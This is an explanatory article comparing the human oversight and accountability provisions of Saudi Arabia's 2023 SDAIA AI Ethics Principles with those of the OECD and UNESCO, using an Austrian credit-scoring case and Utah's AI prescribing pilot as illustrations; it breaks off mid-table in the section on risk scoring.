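# Human oversight and accountability in national AI ethics principles: Saudi Arabia compared with other frameworks

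## What human oversight and accountability mean in AI ethics principles

Human oversight and accountability are common requirements in government principles for the ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI). Human oversight means the arrangements that let people understand, monitor, correct, override or stop an AI system. Accountability is the duty of an identified person or body to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) included both in the AI Ethics Principles it issued in September 2023. Countries word these requirements similarly, but the obligations behind them differ greatly, and an Austrian dispute over a phone contract helps show why.

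A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because her credit standing was insufficient. It relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit rating company, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025), published by SCL, a British society for technology law. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, reports that her credit score was in fact good. She took the matter to the Austrian data protection authority, and the dispute eventually reached the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court.

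Who could have stopped the refusal, and who must answer for it? Three parties matter. Dun & Bradstreet ran the scoring system, which makes it roughly what AI policy calls the developer: whoever builds the system. The operator was the deployer, which uses a system in its own work. The customer was the affected person, whom the decision concerns. (Nothing here turns on whether the scoring software counted as AI. The roles are the same.)

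### Who could have stopped it

Discussions of human oversight usually describe where a person stands in relation to a "loop" of machine decisions. Much of this vocabulary comes from the debate about weapons. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) recounts that Human Rights Watch in 2012 defined human-in-the-loop weapons as robots that can "deliver force only with a human command". The White House uses the same phrase in its nuclear policy, which bars agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to a president's decision to launch.

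The idea also applies easily outside the military. With a human in the loop, a person must approve or make each decision before it takes effect. For example, an employee of the phone company looks at each poor score and decides whether to refuse. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. A supervisor might see refusals as they happen and be able to reverse one. Some texts say "over the loop" instead. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI ethics, distinguishes the two terms: the person over the loop has strategic oversight, but may have less power to intervene or less information. For a phone contract, being on the loop and being over it differ only in degree. With the human out of the loop, the system decides and acts, and nobody can step in at the time.

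Human in command means that people decide whether, when and how to use the system. Like the two loop terms, the phrase spread from ethics guidelines that an EU expert group published in 2019, and the European Commission lists all three as ways to achieve oversight. At the phone company, the people in command were those who chose to buy credit scores and decided what to do with a low one. Almost any system in use has such people, even one that runs with nobody in the loop, so a set of principles that accepts human in command as sufficient oversight rules out very little.

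A single system can also pass through several of these positions. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI app prescribes acne medicine without a doctor's visit. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) sets out the stages:

- For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription before it goes out.
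- For the next 400, the AI sends prescriptions on its own and a physician reviews them weekly afterwards.
- After that, a physician spot-checks at least 10% of them once a month.

The first stage puts a human in the loop. The second is harder to classify because it looks like on-the-loop supervision, but a doctor who reads a prescription days later cannot stop the patient from using it in the meantime. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025), a paper that separates oversight from control, describes this kind of review as looking at a system's past actions rather than changing its outputs. From the 101st patient on, the human is therefore out of the loop for each individual prescription, though a doctor can still correct the treatment.

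People remain in command throughout Utah's pilot of AI prescribing for acne. The state limited the pilot to adults with mild-to-moderate acne and to a fixed list of creams and gels. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that Nolla, the company involved, must report adverse events within 24 hours, along with how often the AI and the reviewing physicians agree. Nolla also sends the state monthly figures on patients and outcomes, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

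None of these labels guarantees that the person does anything useful. An employee who confirms every refusal the score suggests is only nominally in the loop. Psychologists call the underlying habit automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

### Who must answer for it

In the phone customer's case, Dun & Bradstreet could say that it only supplied a score, and the operator could say that it only followed that score. To prevent companies from shifting responsibility in this way, the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, asks for an unbroken chain of human responsibility from a system's design to its outcomes. It divides accountability into auditability and answerability, and answerability puts the burden of justifying a decision on the people who build and use the system.

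Some official texts define accountability more narrowly. In *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, describes it as an ethical, moral or other expectation that guides conduct and lets people explain the reasons for what they did. After a bad outcome, it also implies acting to ensure a better one in future. "Responsibility" can refer simply to a causal link between an actor and an outcome, while "liability" refers to adverse legal consequences. Under this definition, a credit agency could be fully accountable to the phone customer by explaining its score and repairing its model, without paying her anything. The broader definition is more demanding because someone must also bear the consequences. Liability is the part of it that a court or regulator can enforce, for example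 by ordering compensation.

In the Utah pilot, each prescription carries a clinician's name even though no person writes it, Nolla's chief executive told the Los Angeles Times, as HealthDay reports. The name alone doesn't make that clinician accountable, which depends on whether they must explain a bad prescription and whether they can face consequences for it.

Contestability is the ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it reviewed. It requires an explanation, because nobody can argue with a score whose basis is hidden. In the Austrian case, which centred on contestability, a court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved", according to SCL. The Court of Justice of the European Union then held that the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision. Contestability can exist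 without a human in the loop. In that case, a human reviews an automated decision only if the affected person objects, so people who never object get no human review.

### One sentence in four kinds of document

The customer won because her right was set out in a law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The OECD's AI principles contain a very similar idea, that those who run AI systems should provide information that enables people "adversely affected by an AI system to challenge its output". She would have had no case if she could have cited only the OECD principles.

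Governments state their expectations about AI in roughly four kinds of documents. The invented sentence "a person must review any refusal of a service" could appear in any of them.

In a set of ethics principles, the sentence expresses a value, and a phone company that ignores it risks only criticism. In government guidance, the sentence usually comes with practical instructions, such as a checklist or a model procedure, and a company that departs from the guidance may have to explain why to the ministry that wrote it. Both are soft law, meaning official guidance that states expectations but carries no penalty of its own. A government can still write soft law into its purchasing contracts, and a court may consider it when judging whether a company took reasonable care.

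A binding directive for public bodies is an order that a government's own departments must follow. In a directive, the sentence would protect someone whom the tax office turned down, but not the phone customer, because the operator is a private firm. The sentence binds everyone within the law's scope only when it is in a statute, which a regulator or court can enforce. Even then, the scope may be narrow. Some laws sort AI systems into risk tiers, such as "high risk", each with its own duties, so the sentence might bind a credit agency but not a film recommendation service.

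How binding a principle is depends on who issued the document, to whom, and what happens after a breach. The strength of the verb is a poor guide, because soft-law texts often contain "must" and "always", while an official can lose their job for ignoring a "should" in a directive.

### The OECD AI Principles

Two international texts supply much of the language that national principles use, and both are soft law. The earlier is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which contains the five OECD AI Principles in its first half. Ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and a month later G20 leaders welcomed a set of principles drawn from it. The OECD counts 47 adherents to the Recommendation. Countries outside the OECD can adhere to it, as Saudi Arabia did in June 2025, according to Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with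 global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025).

A country that adheres to an OECD Recommendation makes only a political commitment, whereas OECD Decisions are legally binding on members. According to the notes to the OECD (2019) edition, adherents were expected to "do their utmost to fully implement" a Recommendation. In the current edition, the OECD expects them to "do their best".

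The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023 and its AI principles in May 2024, including the passages on oversight and accountability.

| Subject | 2019 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role of people (principle 1.2) | "capacity for human determination" | "capacity for human agency and oversight", including against misuse and uses outside the intended purpose |
| Challenging a result (1.3) | A challenge "based on plain and easy-to-understand information" about the factors and logic | Information that enables a challenge; plain information about factors and logic "where feasible and useful" |
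| Stopping a system (1.4) | No passage | Mechanisms so that harmful systems can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed" |
| Accountability (1.5) | One sentence: AI actors are accountable for proper functioning and for respecting the principles | The same sentence, plus traceability, risk management and responsible business conduct |

The first row matters most for oversight. In its commentary on the 2019 wording, the OECD explained human determination as "a 'human in the loop'". The phrase that replaced it, agency and oversight, is looser, and a person on the loop, or merely in command, could satisfy it. The OECD's published summary of its 2024 changes and the reasons for them does not mention this substitution. The difference is limited, since the older commentary already included human intervention and oversight "as appropriate to the context". Still, a government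 that copied the 2019 phrase into its own principles has a text that leans further towards having a human make the decision than the current OECD text does.

By contrast, the override passage names a concrete power. The principle does not specify who or what does the overriding, but the OECD says in its summary of changes that it should happen "by human interaction".

The OECD moved most of its new accountability text from robustness and safety, where traceability and risk management stood in 2019. Traceability means keeping track of datasets, processes and decisions so that someone can later analyse an output and respond to an inquiry, which is roughly what the phone customer needed from the credit agency. The OECD also added responsible business conduct and co-operation between the companies involved, including suppliers and users. How to divide the blame among them remains open. AI actors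 are accountable "based on their roles", and the term covers everyone who plays an active part in a system's life cycle, so the phone operator and the credit agency would both qualify.

None of the five principles reserves any type of decision for people. Their requirements all depend on the context and the state of the art.

### UNESCO's Recommendation

The member states of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO), 193 according to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*, adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) on 23 November 2021. They are to apply it "on a voluntary basis", passing laws where necessary.

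Under paragraph 35 of the UNESCO text, states should ensure that ethical and legal responsibility can always be attributed, at any stage of an AI system's life, "to physical persons or to existing legal entities". Under paragraph 68, AI systems should not have legal personality themselves, so a company cannot pass responsibility to its software. As in the OECD text, each party's share of responsibility depends on its role. The AI actors who may bear responsibility under the UNESCO text include end-users as well as programmers, businesses and public bodies.

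In this text, human oversight extends beyond one person monitoring one machine to "inclusive public oversight" (paragraph 35), and paragraph 43 adds audits, impact assessments and protection for whistle-blowers. Under the unusually practical provision on contestability, a person whose rights and freedoms a decision affects should be able to learn the reasons for it and make submissions to "a designated staff member" who can review and correct the decision.

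In paragraph 26, UNESCO states that "final human determination should apply" where the impact of a decision is "irreversible or difficult to reverse", or where life and death may be at stake. The text contains no procedure for this. The phrase makes sense only if a human decides before an irreversible act, which amounts to a human in the loop for these decisions. A company might argue that a right of appeal is enough, since a person then decides last, but an appeal would come too late to reverse the act.

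Paragraph 123 sets a stricter rule for health care. States should ensure that humans "always" make the final decision on diagnosis and treatment, with AI assisting. Paragraph 26 probably does not apply to the Utah pilot, because the most likely side effects of the acne creams are redness, dryness or peeling, according to Nolla's chief executive. The pilot does fall under paragraph 123, and fails to meet it from the 101st patient on. The Recommendation is voluntary, so this carries no penalty.

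Under paragraph 36, people may choose to rely on AI "for reasons of efficacy" in limited contexts, but the choice stays with them, and an AI system "can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability". The paragraph ends: "As a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems." The words "as a rule" leave room for exceptions, but the paragraph lists none.

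## Saudi Arabia: what the 2023 AI Ethics Principles require

Saudi Arabia was among the states that adopted UNESCO's Recommendation, as SDAIA notes in its guide to AI ethics for executives, *أخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2024). Less than two years after that vote, SDAIA issued its own principles. One oversight clause in the Arabic text, *مبادئ أخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي* ("AI Ethics Principles", 2023), follows UNESCO's paragraph 26 almost sentence by sentence but omits the phrase "final human determination".

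SDAIA both regulates AI and promotes it. In December 2019 the Saudi cabinet tasked it with regulating the data and AI sectors through policies, standards and controls, and with checking whether government and non-government bodies comply. Its stated mission is to "drive the national agenda for Data & AI", according to Meenagh, Koroleva and Tucker (2024), three lawyers at Latham & Watkins, in their handbook chapter *Artificial Intelligence Law*. They count 66 data and AI objectives among the 96 in Vision 2030, the kingdom's economic plan. SDAIA's aims in the Principles accordingly include economic growth and wider adoption of AI as well as limits on its harms.

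### The 2022 draft and the waiver that SDAIA dropped

SDAIA announced a consultation draft on LinkedIn on 17 August 2022 and took comments until 1 September, according to DataGuidance's *Saudi Arabia* (2022). The kingdom presented the principles for consultation again in mid-September at the Global AI Summit in Riyadh, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia announces AI Ethics Principles for public consultation* (2022). The final text followed on 14 September 2023, according to DataGuidance's *Saudi Arabia* (2023).

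DataGuidance and several law firms call the final text of the Principles "version 2.0", but its Arabic cover reads "first version, September 2023". SDAIA seems to have used the same number twice, since *An analytical framework for an ethics of AI in Saudi Arabia* (Abulaban and Belabes, 2025) lists both the August 2022 and the September 2023 documents as "Version 1.0". "Version 2.0" and "Version 1.0, September 2023" are therefore the same text. JD Supra's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker*, a law-firm survey, describes the Principles as still a draft. This is out of date because SDAIA announced on social media that it had approved the final version, according to Lexis' *Saudi Arabia*.

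The final text omits a waiver that was in the draft. The draft let an organisation build a system that broke the principles if it showed good cause that the system served public health, the protection of lives or the kingdom's vital interests, according to GCC BDI's legal commentary *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority reveals AI Ethics Principles 2.0*. DataGuidance's shorter account of the draft mentions only an exclusion for AI that maintains public health and safety. GCC BDI reads the removal as a sign that SDAIA now wants ethics to underpin every project without exception.

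Dropping the waiver also removed a conflict. The systems most likely to qualify for it, such as software that ranks emergency patients, are the ones for which SDAIA now requires human oversight because lives depend on them. Removing the waiver was a small concession, though, because the rules carry no penalty. The final text also has no exemption for security or defence bodies.

### Scope, principles and risk tiers

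The SDAIA Principles apply to all public, private and non-profit bodies, and to individuals, that develop or adopt solutions based on AI. There are seven:

1. Integrity and fairness
2. Privacy and security
3. Humanity
4. Social and environmental benefits
5. Reliability and safety
6. Transparency and explainability
7. Accountability and responsibility

The same seven principles appear in SDAIA's later risk management framework, according to Gowling WLG's *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations*.

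SDAIA divides a system's life into four stages: planning and design, data preparation, building and performance measurement, and application and follow-up. Under each principle, it lists more specific instructions, called controls, for each stage. This makes the text more practical than the OECD's or UNESCO's, because an engineer cleaning data can look up what applies to that task. It also scatters the provisions on any one subject, especially those on human oversight.

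The final text added four risk tiers.

| Risk tier | What falls in it | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Little or none | Spam filters, for example | No restrictions, though SDAIA recommends following the principles |
| Limited | Technical programs "relating to function, development and performance" | The principles apply |
| High | Systems that pose a high risk to basic human rights | The principles, the relevant laws, and assessments before and after "conformity" |
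| Unacceptable | Social scoring, the exploitation of children, distorting behaviour in ways likely to cause harm | SDAIA does not permit them |

SDAIA doesn't say who assigns a system to a tier or which body carries out the conformity assessments, and Meenagh and colleagues found no further details on those assessments in the English edition. In practice, organisations classify their own systems. SDAIA also gives no examples of high-risk systems, so a credit agency could classify its score as a limited-risk "technical program" and there would be no SDAIA list to check that decision against.

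SDAIA tells organisations to take measures in keeping with a system's risk level, but it doesn't set a different amount of human oversight for each risk tier. The oversight provisions apply under their own conditions, which are separate from the tiers.

### When a person must be able to step in

Abulaban and Belabes compare SDAIA's principles with those of UNESCO and the EU. UNESCO and the EU each give human oversight its own heading, while SDAIA spreads its oversight provisions over several principles. The broadest is in Principle 7.

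Principle 7 requires organisations to apply appropriate human oversight, governance and management across a system's whole life cycle, so that mechanisms exist to avoid harm and misuse. "Appropriate" is open to interpretation, but one design-stage control is more specific. The organisation is to design the system so that it can monitor the system's decisions, and those decisions must be "subject to intervention by authorised users". The organisation then uses specific mechanisms of governance and human oversight to set the necessary checks and levels of autonomy.

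This is roughly human-on-the-loop oversight. At least one person in the organisation has to be able to step in, so a system that nobody could interrupt or correct would fail the control. But SDAIA sets no ceiling on autonomy, doesn't specify when intervention has to be possible, and lets the organisation decide who counts as "authorised". An insurer could let software settle claims by itself, give two supervisors the power to reverse its decisions, and record this as its chosen level of autonomy. That would literally satisfy the control, even if the supervisors only saw claims after the rejection letters had gone out.

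Under Principle 7, staff are also to document and organise data so that "human intervention and control" is easier at later stages. Clear ownership and approval rules during the building stage should leave room for human judgement. Before a model goes live, and after successful tests and rounds of user acceptance, the organisation has to review and approve it. This approval step puts a human in command. The wording is more tentative for the period after launch, when the organisation may define alerts as part of its risk procedures, and these "may need" human oversight.

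The clause modelled on UNESCO, in Principle 5, requires human oversight to be available when a system makes decisions whose effect "cannot be remedied" or decisions about preserving life. The Arabic verb is *yatawaffar*, which means to be present or at hand. UNESCO's wording for such cases is "final human determination should apply".

SDAIA uses "must" where UNESCO uses "should", but its requirement is weaker. Available oversight can mean that a person watches while the machine decides, or perhaps that someone is on call, and neither arrangement gives that person the final decision. SDAIA's requirement also applies to fewer cases. UNESCO includes effects that are difficult to reverse, such as a wrongly refused benefit that takes two years and legal help to restore. SDAIA also omits UNESCO's closing statement that people should not, as a rule, cede life and death decisions to AI.

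A lawyer could argue for a stricter reading of the clause. Principle 7 already requires oversight and the possibility of intervention for every system that the principles bind, so Principle 5 would add nothing if it required only the same. On this reading, irreparable decisions need closer oversight, such as approval in advance. However, SDAIA didn't define human oversight in its glossary, and it chose other wording although UNESCO's stronger phrase was available.

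SDAIA may have chosen the looser wording with self-driving vehicles in mind, since its example of a safety risk is one that fails to recognise people as living beings. Nobody can approve each turn of the wheel in advance, so requiring a person to make every life-or-death decision would prohibit self-driving vehicles. A remote operator, however, could satisfy a rule that oversight must be available. The looser wording also applies to hospitals, where a doctor would have time to decide.

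Principle 5 also states that organisations should not use AI for social scoring or large-scale surveillance, the same two uses named in UNESCO's paragraph 26. SDAIA lists social scoring in its unacceptable tier as well, which means it does not permit the practice. Large-scale surveillance appears only in Principle 5, under the weaker "should not", and is not among the examples in the banned tier.

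SDAIA's Principle 3, on humanity, requires designers and engineers to give priority to systems centred on people, so that automated decisions do not operate autonomously "without regard for human rights and social and cultural values". The more natural reading is that a system may decide alone as long as its makers have built in regard for rights and values, though the clause could also be treating autonomy itself as the problem. On the first reading, it governs the content of decisions and doesn't require a person to be involved in any of them. After launch, periodic evaluations check that results don't conflict with those rights and values, and whoever is responsible for the system must correct it if they do.

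SDAIA refers to the kingdom's values without specifying them. Abulaban and Belabes want it to start from Sharīʿah, which they describe as a complete code for Muslim life, in defining those values. They also stress the family, citing the article of the Basic Law of Governance under which the state endeavours to strengthen family bonds. Neither Sharīʿah nor the family appears in the Principles. The people who build a system, and later those who run it, therefore have to work out for themselves whether an automated decision conflicts with Saudi values.

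Principle 2, which covers privacy, includes a provision on human approval. An organisation may design a system that profiles particular individuals or groups only if its chief data officer approves or a sector regulator's code of conduct allows it. Here SDAIA does identify the official who must decide, but that officer approves only the system, and no one has to approve the individual profiles it produces.

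### Moral responsibility, and a phrase found only in English

In SDAIA's Arabic text, Principle 7 also gives designers, developers, those responsible for AI systems, and assessors "moral responsibility" for decisions that may put individuals and communities at risk. SDAIA defines a person "responsible for" a system as anyone who manages, applies or uses AI to achieve particular goals, in other words, the deployer. Assessors audit systems.

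Under SDAIA's principles, the people who design, develop and implement a system should be identified, and stakeholders should be able to contact them. Principle 5 also requires stakeholders to sign off on all important decision points in the design, and one stated purpose is to place responsibility on those who approve them. An organisation that follows these controls will have a record of who agreed to what. This helps accountability considerably, since an outsider can find someone who owes an explanation. However, SDAIA specifies no consequence for that person beyond a moral one.

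A summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority reveals AI Ethics Principles 2.0*, may give English readers a different impression. According to the summary, the accountability principle holds a longer list of people "and the technology itself ethically responsible and liable". This would be remarkable if true, because UNESCO's Recommendation, which Saudi Arabia adopted, rejects legal personality for AI systems.

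The Arabic sentence does not describe the technology as responsible. SDAIA's definitions also suggest that it is not, because a developer, an assessor or a person responsible for a system must be a "natural or legal person", meaning a human being or an organisation. The sentence does not refer to legal liability either. The Arabic *masʾūliyya* can mean either responsibility or liability, but SDAIA qualifies it with *akhlāqiyya*, "moral" or "ethical".

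Baker McKenzie's phrase "the technology itself" probably comes from SDAIA's own English edition. Meenagh and colleagues quote the words "ethically responsible and liable" from that edition, and Baker McKenzie's sentence closely follows the same passage, though Meenagh and colleagues condense the list of those responsible to anyone involved with an AI system. The error would then be in the English edition, which also differs from the Arabic on other points.

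| Subject | Arabic text | English edition, as law firms report it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who comes within scope | Those who develop or adopt AI | Also those who use it or are affected by it, including consumers (Baker McKenzie) |
| Who bears responsibility under Principle 7 | Designers, developers, those responsible for systems, assessors | Also vendors, procurers, owners and "the technology itself" (Baker McKenzie) |
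| Kind of responsibility | Moral | "Ethically responsible and liable" (Meenagh and colleagues) |
| Who may approve profiling | The chief data officer | The compliance officer (Meenagh and colleagues) |
| Credit data | Absent from the definition of sensitive data | Sensitive data (Meenagh and colleagues) |
| How SDAIA checks compliance | By measuring it through voluntary registration | Also by audits and investigations (Meenagh and colleagues) |

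There are too many differences to be explained by a single translation mistake. The English edition contains the risk tiers and badges introduced in the final text, so it isn't just a translation of the 2022 draft, though parts of it may preserve older wording. Arabic is the kingdom's official language, and the Arabic text doesn't give any English version equal standing, so the Arabic is the safer guide where the two conflict. A foreign company that relies on the English will expect more enforcement than the Arabic provides for, while an organisation that relies on the Arabic may overlook the English edition's stricter treatment of credit data.

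### Four officers and a checklist

Inside each organisation, SDAIA requires the appointment of people to four roles:

- The head of the organisation, or its data management officer, is responsible for its AI ethics practices. This person approves the ethics plan and the annual ethics report, and is the contact with SDAIA.
- The compliance officer is the strategic lead, who develops the ethics strategy and makes sure that outside parties keep to data protection principles.
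- The AI officer is the operational lead. The work includes drawing up the ethics plan, with targets and performance indicators, and educating staff.
- The AI system assessor audits systems and issues reports on how the organisation develops, uses and buys AI.

None of the four has to review individual decisions. They run a programme, which makes them humans in command, while the "authorised users" of Principle 7 are the people who might intervene. A small firm could presumably give several roles to one person, since SDAIA doesn't require them to be separate.

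In public bodies, the reporting line is a weakness. The compliance officer reports directly to the data management officer, who appears to be the official who must approve profiling under Principle 2. A compliance officer with doubts about a profiling system would have to take them to the superior who approved it. That superior may resolve the problem, delegate it or, "if necessary", escalate it to SDAIA. SDAIA doesn't list a way for the compliance officer to escalate a problem to it directly.

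The checklist at the end of the SDAIA Principles has 75 numbered items and no pass mark. The items include 28 for planning and design and 20 for the period after launch. SDAIA notes which principle each item belongs to and whether the item binds third parties, such as suppliers.

The first item is whether the organisation has designed an appropriate level of oversight for the system and its use. The organisation then has to consider whether its design prevents excessive trust in the system, or over-reliance on it, "using the necessary human intervention mechanism". SDAIA thus recognised automation bias, but its remedy is odd because the person who is supposed to intervene is the one who over-relies on the system, so adding a human doesn't prevent the problem. A later item comes closer to addressing this, as it covers whether the designers of the user interface took account of human psychology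 to avoid confusion, confirmation bias and mental fatigue.

Under another item, organisations are to check that they have a strategy for shutting the system down, or intervening in how it works, when it doesn't operate as required. SDAIA doesn't mention switching a system off anywhere else in the text. The seven principles require that people be able to intervene in decisions, but an organisation could follow every control in them without planning a shutdown.

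Compensation also appears only in the checklist. One item is whether mechanisms exist that allow compensation for harm or a negative effect, and the next is whether end users and outside parties are told about it. An organisation that answers "no" to both has broken no rule. The two items still go further than the OECD's accountability principle.

SDAIA includes a set of tools in an appendix, one of which is an algorithm assessment for systems that decide automatically or support decisions with a large effect on people. The assessment should show the importance and weight of human oversight in the system, but SDAIA doesn't give a method for measuring either.

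### What an affected person can ask for

The Arabic scope clause does not mention people affected by AI systems, so it places no duties on them, but the controls under Principle 6 set out several things they can expect. People likely to be affected by a system should understand how it reaches its results and have access to the reasoning behind its decisions. Those decisions must be traceable, and there must be a procedure for recording and handling complaints.

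The most concrete provision lets affected individuals or groups request clarifying information from the developer of a system or whoever is responsible for it. SDAIA says this makes it possible to identify and analyse the AI's decision, and so easier to review and explain it. But SDAIA doesn't appoint anyone to carry out the review or set a deadline for it, and no control gives those affected a right to a new decision by a human. UNESCO's text at least calls for a staff member who can review and correct a decision.

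A customer like the Austrian woman with the phone contract could therefore ask the operator or the credit agency why she had failed the credit check. She could also lodge a complaint, and she should be able to find the names of the people who built and ran the system. If the explanation showed that her score was wrong, she would depend on the company's goodwill to get it corrected.

The explanation itself could contain little detail. In the appendix, SDAIA acknowledges that some methods of explaining a model make it more complex or reduce its performance, and it advises organisations to justify their level of explainability with a cost-benefit analysis. The organisation performs this analysis, and affected people have no say in it.

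A person seeking compensation would need to rely on something other than the AI Ethics Principles. Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law lets individuals claim compensation for material or moral damage, according to Meenagh and colleagues, and breaches can bring fines of up to 5 million riyals. A claim would have to rest on the misuse of personal data, because a poor decision by an AI system does not in itself breach the law.

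### Registration and badges

Lawyers disagree about how binding the Principles are, though more in tone than in substance. Morrison Foerster's *Saudi Arabia* describes SDAIA as the "regulatory, supervisory, and enforcement authority" under them. GCC BDI found the scope obligatory in some places and optional in others, and asked for clarity. The confusion comes from SDAIA's Arabic wording, which defines an "applying body" as one that must comply with the ethics, then describes registration as voluntary.

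The SDAIA Principles use the word "must" many times, but they are soft law. Meenagh and colleagues conclude that the Principles are not legally binding and carry no specific penalties for breaches, and they know of no powers SDAIA has to enforce them. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* similarly describes SDAIA's AI guidance in general as non-binding unless it is linked to an enforceable law, such as the data protection law.

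SDAIA relies on encouragement instead. An organisation may register voluntarily, and SDAIA may then follow up and measure its compliance, help it assess itself, review its reports and make recommendations. To measure compliance, SDAIA considers the organisation's progress through the checklist, the results of internal or external ethics assessments, its goals and performance indicators, and the compliance level and badges it has already achieved. All of this information comes from the organisation or from assessors it works with. In the Arabic text, SDAIA measures compliance only through registration, so it has no regular way of knowing how an unregistered company treats people.

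SDAIA may reward companies with badges that reflect how mature the ethical practices behind a product or service are. GCC BDI expects the badges to help end users identify trustworthy AI, which would give companies a commercial reason to comply. Whether this works depends on how hard a badge is to earn, which SDAIA hadn't settled in 2023. It promised a separate guide to the badge categories and how it would award them.

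## Saudi Arabia: how the principles have been applied since 2023

SDAIA's spokesman, Saeed Al-Shahrani, told the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) that AI ethics no longer lacks principles and that the main gap is their "operational translation". By this he meant turning ideas such as fairness and accountability into engineering requirements, standard tests and controls that bind developers. Saudi Arabia has produced more than 12 tools for governing AI, an SDAIA adviser said in Al Eqtisadiah's *السعودية تطور أكثر من 12 أداة للحوكمة وتنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Nearly all of those issued since 2023 are guidance, and the most demanding, the Responsible AI Policy, is still a draft.

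### Human review of generative AI

In 2024 SDAIA issued two guidelines on generative AI. One is for the public, including developers, and the other covers government transactions, according to JD Supra. The second requires government bodies to keep restricted data out of generative AI tools and have a person review all outputs, according to CMS's summary.

The government guideline is the closest SDAIA has come to requiring a human in the loop. An official who has a chatbot draft a letter must read the draft, however low the stakes, whereas the 2023 Principles require only that an authorised user be able to intervene.

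However, the rule covers only generative AI in government, so older software that scores or ranks applicants for a public service falls outside it. A ministry could therefore be stricter about a chatbot's meeting notes than about a ranking that decides who gets help first. CMS also classes the guideline as non-binding, although it describes the requirements as strict.

SDAIA has since taken a similar approach to the media. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia sets out AI principles for media* describes principles under which journalists and content creators should not treat generative AI as an authoritative source. The principles emphasize human verification and include accountability throughout the life of a piece of content. According to CMS, SDAIA's separate guidelines on deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated images, video or audio, cover the duties of both the developers and the users of the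 tools.

### AI offices and self-assessment

At its Global AI Summit in September 2024, SDAIA published an AI Adoption Framework, a guide to strategy, staffing, performance indicators and risk management for organisations adopting AI. It also announced that 23 government entities had set up AI offices, according to Ajel News' *SDAIA Launches AI Framework to Promote Ethical, Responsible Use of Advanced Technologies* (2024). That figure doesn't measure how often these offices have corrected or stopped a system.

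An online self-assessment tool followed in December 2024. Al-Shahrani describes SDAIA's approach as "flexible regulation", which gives companies tools to assess themselves and avoids complicated bureaucratic procedures. As with the 2023 checklist, a company that misjudges its own system will probably misjudge it in the self-assessment too.

SDAIA wants public bodies to use more AI. In June 2026 it invited comments on a draft "AI First" policy, according to the news site Sada (2026). Akhbaar24 (2026) reported that the policy's aims include higher productivity and lower costs, within a framework of governance and responsible use. If agencies follow the rule on reviewing generative output, officials will have more to read as AI use grows, which will reduce the savings.

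### The National AI Risk Management Framework

SDAIA's most detailed procedure is the National AI Risk Management Framework, which applies to government and private organisations of every size and sector. Sources disagree on its date. Gowling WLG says it was published in April 2026, but Arab News' *Kingdom launches framework for responsible AI adoption*, citing the Saudi Press Agency, reports that it was launched in July. The regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert gives 14 July as the date of adoption, in *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority adopted National Framework* (2026). SDAIA may have finished the text in April and launched it in July. The US International Trade Administration's *Saudi Arabia ICT* is out of date in calling it a draft.

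The framework's general principles, unlike the 2023 text, rest on Islamic values, which Gowling WLG lists as justice, transparency, protecting rights, human dignity and doing no harm. SDAIA then sets out a process that organisations repeat for as long as they run a system. Gowling WLG counts five phases:

1. **Context and scope.** The organisation describes the system, its permitted and forbidden uses, its data and its users.
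2. **Identification.** It lists the risks and sorts them into seven categories.
3. **Assessment.** It scores each risk.
4. **Treatment.** It avoids, reduces, transfers or accepts each risk.
5. **Monitoring.** It tracks performance and errors, reviews the risks when something changes, and handles incidents.

The first phase matters most for human oversight. Organisations have to define how much the system does by itself and how much a person is involved, including where human checks are required. The 2023 text already required them to set a level of autonomy, but now an auditor can compare the written record with what staff do. SDAIA still sets no limit on autonomy. An organisation that records "fully automatic, no checks" has completed this step, though it would still have to score and treat the resulting risks.

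One of the seven risk categories in the second phase is human-machine interaction, which covers over-reliance on the system, too much trust in it and loss of human control. Gowling WLG lists the other six as bias and harm, privacy and security, misinformation, harmful use, socioeconomic and environmental impacts, and safety and limitations. The Saudi newspaper Okaz divides the seven differently, with separate categories for cybersecurity and explainability. In 2023 automation bias was little more than a checklist item. An organisation now has to score it as a separate risk and assign an owner to any safeguard it adds.

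#### How the score works

Organisations grade the likelihood of each risk from 1 to 4, and its impact from 1 to 4, and multiply the two:

Risk level = likelihood × impact

Likelihood is an annual probability that depends on how widely people use the system, how strong the safeguards are, how easily things go wrong, and whether similar problems have happened before. Impact depends on how severe the harm is, how many people or systems it affects, how sensitive the data or decisions are, and how quickly someone can remedy the harm. SDAIA reserves "catastrophic" for the worst cases, such as threats to public safety, loss of basic rights, or large leaks of sensitive data.

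| Likelihood in a year | Low impact (1) | Medium impact (2) | High impact (3) | Catastrophic impact (4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
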